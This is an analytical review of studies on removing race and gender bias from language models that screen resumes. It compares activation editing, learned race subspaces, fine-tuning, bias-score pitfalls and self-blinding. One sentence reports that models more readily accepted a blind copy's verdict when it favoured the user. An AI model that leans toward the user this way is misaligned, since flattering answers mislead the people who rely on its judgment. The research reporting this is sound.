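To check whether the edit damaged the models, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, including law and physics.

| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Score after the edit | Score before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | 69.48% | 73.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | 76.18% | 77.29% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | 75.19% | 75.67% |
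| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 79.82% | 79.92% |

Mistral and Gemma-2 27B lost a negligible amount of accuracy, but Gemma-3 12B got almost four more questions wrong in every hundred. Both Gemma-3 models lost more than the other two, and they were also the models that zero-ablation impaired. Karvonen and Marks advise choosing the model carefully, or refining the edit, when a model has activations as large as those of the Gemma-3 models.

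MMLU measures general knowledge and reasoning, so it cannot show whether an edited model still picks good candidates. A direct test would compare the model's choices with expert ratings of the same resumes.

### The effect on how many candidates the models accept

Acceptance rates offer a rough check on whether the edit changed anything besides the treatment of race and gender. In the simple context they hardly moved, changing by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic context, with Meta's text, some changed a lot:

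| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change | Largest change that closing the gaps could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −6.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | +3.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | +13.5 | 6.4 |

Karvonen and Marks write that these changes mainly reflect the correction of bias. The last column, calculated from their figures, tests that explanation. Let $A$ be the overall acceptance rate, $R$ the race gap and $G$ the gender gap. If the two gaps simply add up, the most favored group, Black women, has a rate of $A + (R+G)/2$, and the least favored, White men, has a rate of $A - (R+G)/2$. Removing the bias means bringing all four groups to one rate. If that rate lies somewhere between the old ones, the overall rate can change by at most

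$$\frac{R+G}{2}$$

For Gemma-3 12B, this is half the sum of 10.3 and 2.6, or about 6.4 points. A rise of 13.5 points would need combined gaps of 27 points, more than twice what the model had.

The rates by race support the same conclusion without assuming that the gaps add up. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 58.6 percent of Black candidates and 48.3 percent of White ones. Afterwards it accepted about 67 percent of both. The rate rose even for Black candidates, whom the model had favored, so the edit must have raised acceptance overall as well as narrowing the gap. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate also rose in the General Motors test, from 59 to 74 percent, despite the instruction to accept only the top 10 percent.

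Mistral's drop of 6.8 points is within the limit, so bias correction could explain it. Its acceptance rate for White candidates stayed at about 33 or 34 percent, while its rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5 percent to about 33. The race gap closed almost entirely because the edited model rejected more Black candidates. Moving activations to a midpoint between the two groups does not necessarily move their acceptance rates to a midpoint.

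Greater leniency does not explain why Gemma-3 12B's race gap nearly disappeared. If the model had kept the same preference, measured in log odds, and had only become more likely to say yes, the gap would have shrunk from 10.3 points to about 9. The edit reduced it to 0.2. But the edit also noticeably changed how the model screens resumes, and the paper does not establish why. The race and gender directions may overlap with something else that affects the decision, such as how critically the model reads a resume. The midpoints may also be a poor fit for resumes, since they come from short questions about visas and mortgages. Running the edit with midpoints measured on resumes would help separate these explanations.

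## Whether the edit generalizes and how it compares with other remedies

Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions using short synthetic questions. Editing those directions also reduced hiring bias on real resumes, with texts from two employers, and when a college was the only clue to race. They conclude that the directions capture something fundamental about how the models represent race. Karvonen considers the result one of the strongest examples so far of a practical use for interpretability, the study of models' internal computations.

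For that view to be justified, the edit should work in settings unlike the ones it came from, do better than simpler remedies, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The tests in new settings were fairly narrow. All the resumes came from information technology, and the only groups were Black and White men and women. The researchers used the third company text, Palantir's, only with commercial models, which they could not edit.

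### A race representation that often failed to transfer

Shortly before, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had reported much weaker generalization in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented college and job applicants. Each profile contained little more than a name and three qualifications, such as grades, clubs and recommendation letters. Gemma favored White and Asian applicants, while LLaMA favored Asian and Latino ones. Instructions also worked poorly here. Gemma's hiring bias more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and several other instructions made it reject every applicant.

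Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that carry the model's information about race. They ran the model on two applicants and copied the part of the activation inside the subspace from the first run to the second. They adjusted the subspace until the model treated the second applicant as if they had the first applicant's name. In Gemma, the best subspace reproduced the effect of changing the name in 85 percent of admissions cases. To reduce the bias, they replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average over all races.

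To score bias, they give each profile a name from each of four races and take the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting a yes as 100 and a no as 0. The score is 0 if race never matters and 50 if the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two. Averaging lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. It also overshot somewhat, moving Gemma's admission rate from 62 to 58 percent for White applicants and from 50 to 63 percent for Black applicants. In LLaMA, averaging reduced the score by a third in admissions but increased it in hiring.

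The next step was to take the subspace learned from Gemma's admissions decisions and use it elsewhere:

| New setting | Bias score, race averaging | Change in acceptance rate | Bias score, random subspace removed | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4 | 7.3 → 4.0 | +6 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37 | 9.5 → 6.5 | +23 |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 → 4.8 | +21 | 22.3 → 23.0 | −5 |

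*Changes in acceptance rate are in percentage points.*

The bias score fell in all three settings, but with the bulleted list it fell because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average worked about as well as replacing the race subspace. The edit succeeded only in hiring, and even there a random subspace of the same size produced more than two thirds of the improvement. Nothing transferred usefully in LLaMA.

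Nguyen and Tan's two prompts differed in selectivity as well as format, although they describe the switch to a list as a seemingly harmless change of format. The original told Gemma to be very selective and gave the university's acceptance rate as 1 percent, while the list version told it to consider carefully and gave 20 percent. The failure may therefore have as much to do with the stated selectivity as with the bullets. A subspace learned from the list version did work moderately well on the original prompt, which Nguyen and Tan found puzzling.

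Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and chose synthetic questions partly as a test of whether their own directions would transfer. The two methods differ in several ways that could explain why one transferred and the other mostly did not:

| | Learned race subspace | Race direction from averages |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Gemma 2B, LLaMA 3.2 3B | Four models of 12 to 27 billion parameters |
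| **Source** | A search trained on decisions that often changed with the name | The difference between group averages on varied questions |
| **Size** | 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma, 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA | One dimension |
| **Place** | One layer, last token only | Every layer, every token |

The size of the subspace seems a likely cause. The subspace covers about a quarter of Gemma's activation, so it probably contains a good deal besides race, and removing it disturbs much more than removing a single direction does. In the original admissions task, removing a random subspace of that size made Gemma reject every applicant.

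Where the edit is applied may also affect how well it generalizes. At the last token, just before the model answers, the activation may mix the applicant's race with the model's developing decision in a way that depends on the prompt's wording. Karvonen and Marks also edit the tokens of the applicant's name, where the representation of race may vary less between prompts. Their averages come from dozens of different kinds of decision, so anything peculiar to one prompt should largely cancel out. Larger models may also represent race more consistently.

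Neither paper isolates the cause. Running Karvonen and Marks's edit on Gemma 2B with Nguyen and Tan's prompts would be a good start. If the edit worked, model size could not be the whole explanation.

### Fine-tuning

Karvonen and Marks did not try fine-tuning, the standard way to change a model's behavior by training it further on examples of the desired behavior. When a reader asked about this, Karvonen agreed that it would be a good test but doubted that it would be simple. He said the models already treated the groups equally on the synthetic questions, so training on those questions would have nothing to correct. He also guessed that developers had already trained the models extensively to reduce bias, since their fairness on existing tests was unlikely to be an accident. The edit had also worked so well in every setting tried that a comparison might need even less familiar settings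 to show a difference.

Karvonen and Marks had a better training set than the one the first point rules out. Their resumes produced large gaps with Meta's text, so one could train a model to give both versions of each resume the same answer, then test it with General Motors' text and resumes from another occupation. Fine-tuning could hardly shrink the average gap more than the edit did, but it might well have milder side effects, especially in Gemma-3 12B, where the edit lowered general ability and made the model noticeably more lenient.

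Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) provide indirect evidence in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, which tests four remedies on ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their test, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicts the stereotype. The most successful remedy, BiasEdit, trains small networks to adjust some of the model's weights. It reduced the targeted stereotypes in 72.5 percent of runs, compared with 45 percent for an instruction, 42.5 percent for removing a bias direction at the last five layers, and 35 percent for removing it at a single layer.

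This weakly favors training. BiasEdit appears to have been trained on many of the StereoSet items that the researchers used for testing, and its results varied far more than those of the other remedies. The direction-removal methods were also cruder than affine concept editing because they set the component to zero, and only in late layers.

### Hiding race and gender from the model

An employer could also delete the name, pronouns and email address before the model reads the resume. In Karvonen and Marks's main test, this would make the two versions of each resume identical, so any remaining gap would be random variation. The main test therefore can't show that the edit is better than deletion.

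Marks has raised the same problem with an interpretability method he helped develop, which stopped a classifier from using gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. He later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. He wrote that he would worry about the method until someone found a task where it succeeded and deletion failed.

The college test comes close to being such a task, because the preference for candidates from Howard and Morehouse was present even when resumes had no names, and the edit removed most of it. An employer could also delete the college, but may have good reasons to want to know where someone studied, and each further deletion removes information about the candidate along with the demographic clue.

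In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also start from the problem of indirect clues. They studied models that predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is helpful. They used what users had written about themselves, rather than labels for gender or country, to find the directions to erase. This often matched or beat erasure based on labels. It would be risky in hiring because candidates write mostly about their qualifications, and the edit could erase that information too.

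Another option is to let the model consult a copy of itself that isn't given the sensitive information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They adapted 65 of the yes/no questions by Tamkin and colleagues and wrote each one for two genders and four races, plus a blind version that left out both and called the person "they". They used the model's answer to the blind version as a baseline and measured how far its other answers differed from it.

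| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

*Average distance from the blind answer, in log odds. A distance of 1.34 would move a 50 percent chance of a yes to about 79 percent, or to 21 percent in the other direction.*

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favored Black people under all three. Every instruction also moved the answers further from what the model would have said without knowing the person's group. The interview-rate gap doesn't capture this shift, because it stays the same when an instruction changes every group's answers equally.

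Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. The models chose to use it in at most 35 percent of cases, and almost never when simply told not to discriminate. When they did use it, they often left clues to race or gender in the question. When Qwen was told to ignore race and gender, 78 percent of its questions still contained gendered pronouns. So the researchers wrote a blind question themselves, one that omitted race and gender, and showed the model the copy's answer. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers came closer to the blind ones than under any instruction, and no significant bias by race or gender remained.

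This success depends on someone removing the clues correctly, which is much harder for a resume than for a one-paragraph question. A blind copy may still infer the candidate's race from "Howard University." If the removal is reliable, an employer could use the copy's answer and skip the consultation. The consultation adds a record of when the model overrules its blind copy. In a separate test on personal disputes, both models generally accepted the copy's verdict more readily when it favored the user.

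Decisions made without seeing names would also be a good standard for judging the edit. Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edited models' decisions with decisions on fully anonymous resumes, but the college test allows a rough check on Gemma-3 12B. Without the edit, the model accepted about 54 percent of the nameless resumes, almost the same as with names, and with the edit it accepted about 69 percent. The added college affiliation makes this an imperfect baseline, but the result doesn't suggest that hiding names would have made the model as lenient as the edit did.

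### Side effects and controls

Chand and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether reducing one bias makes others worse. They targeted race, gender, religion and profession in turn and measured all four each time. The score they used combines fairness with coherence, which is whether the model prefers a sensible continuation to an irrelevant one. The remedies significantly improved the score for the targeted category in only 20.6 percent of cases, and significantly worsened the score for another category in 31.5 percent of comparisons.

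The second figure may overstate how often bias increased, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. It also leaves out cases where a remedy improved a category it did not target. Still, it is a good reason to check traits other than the one a remedy targets. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together, so their results can't show whether editing race alone would have changed the gender gap. They did not measure gaps by age, religion, disability, pregnancy or political affiliation. Veldanda and colleagues had found gaps for pregnancy and political affiliation with resumes from the same collection, so testing those two would have needed little new material.

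A bias score can also improve for the wrong reason. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied this with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some of its questions don't give enough information, and the right answer is "unknown". For these, the score is

$$s = r\,(2p - 1)$$

where $r$ is how often the model gives an answer other than "unknown", and $p$ is how often such answers fit the stereotype. If $p$ is 0.6 and the model always names someone, the score is 0.2. If it does so only half the time, the score falls to 0.1, although its preference is the same.

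This happened when Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B away from stereotypes. The score on unclear questions fell in all eleven categories, and so did the rate of answering. On questions with a clear answer, where the score does not depend on how often the model answers, the score fell in eight categories and rose in two, age and religion. On the age questions, a one-line instruction reduced the preference for stereotypes more than steering did. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering lowered the preference in all six categories tested and hardly changed how often the model answered. Whether an edit works as intended can depend on the model.

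Karvonen and Marks's models could answer only yes or no, so they could not switch to answering "unknown". The nearest equivalent is a change in how many candidates they accept, which even in Gemma-3 12B was far too small to explain why the race gap disappeared. Li and colleagues also used a much stronger intervention. They subtracted eight times the activation's component along the direction, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, whereas affine concept editing only moves it to the midpoint.

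Karvonen and Marks don't report a test with a random direction, but Li and colleagues ran one, and it hardly changed the results on the age questions. This makes it less likely that Karvonen and Marks closed the gaps just by disturbing the models, but it isn't conclusive, because they edited every layer and Li and colleagues edited only one. A random direction is also a weak control, because an activation usually has only a small component along it. A stronger control would be to edit along a direction that separates two arbitrary sets of White names. If that left the race gap unchanged, the case for a specific effect would be much stronger.

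Even a successful edit along one direction leaves information about race in the model. Suppose half the activations for one group lie at −1 along some coordinate and half at 1, while those for the other group all lie at 0. Both averages are 0, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that linear methods only prevent linear classifiers from recovering the information. Language models are not linear, so later layers could in principle still recover race after the edit.

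Simai and colleagues propose a stronger method. They train one network to compress the activation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version plus a label for the sensitive trait. Training also penalizes information about the trait in the compressed version. They prove that if the second network rebuilds the activation perfectly and the compressed version is independent of the trait, the compressed version keeps everything in the activation except the trait.

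The proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the trait. Resumes violate this assumption because colleges, neighborhoods and memberships correlate with race. Removing all information about race from a model would therefore also remove some information that an employer legitimately wants. A weaker edit that only stops the model from acting on race may be better for hiring.

### Whether hiring bias suits interpretability

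Marks has argued that interpretability researchers should try to solve practical problems and compare their methods fairly with ones that don't use interpretability. An account of a model's internals can look convincing and still be wrong, but it is more likely to be right if it helps to solve a problem that other methods can't. The alternatives he lists include instructions, examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning. Karvonen and Marks's edit clearly beat instructions on the models they tested, but they did not compare it with examples in the prompt or fine-tuning.

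He has also argued that when a problem is easy to trigger and to detect from a model's answers, standard training will usually solve it better than interpretability. Interpretability is more promising when the answers don't give enough information. For example, a model might be concealing something it has learned, or all the nurses in the training data might be women and all the professors men.

By this rule, standard training looks like the right remedy for hiring bias. One can detect the bias by changing a name and comparing two answers, and the same comparison provides as many training examples as needed. The best counterargument is that someone must first think of a prompt that reveals the bias. These models looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added a few pages about the employer, and no developer can test every employer's text in advance. Training might fix only the prompts it covers.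 The edit needed no examples of biased decisions, which would be an advantage if it worked as well as fine-tuning on prompts that were new to both. Until someone runs that comparison, the edit is good evidence that the race direction is real and affects decisions, but not that interpretability was needed to fix the problem.

The edit also requires access to the model's activations while the model runs. An employer or software vendor with an open model can apply the edit on its own computers. Customers of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini can't, though the companies that run those models could apply it for them. These customers can still remove names, run paired tests with their own job ads, and ask for a second, blind reading.
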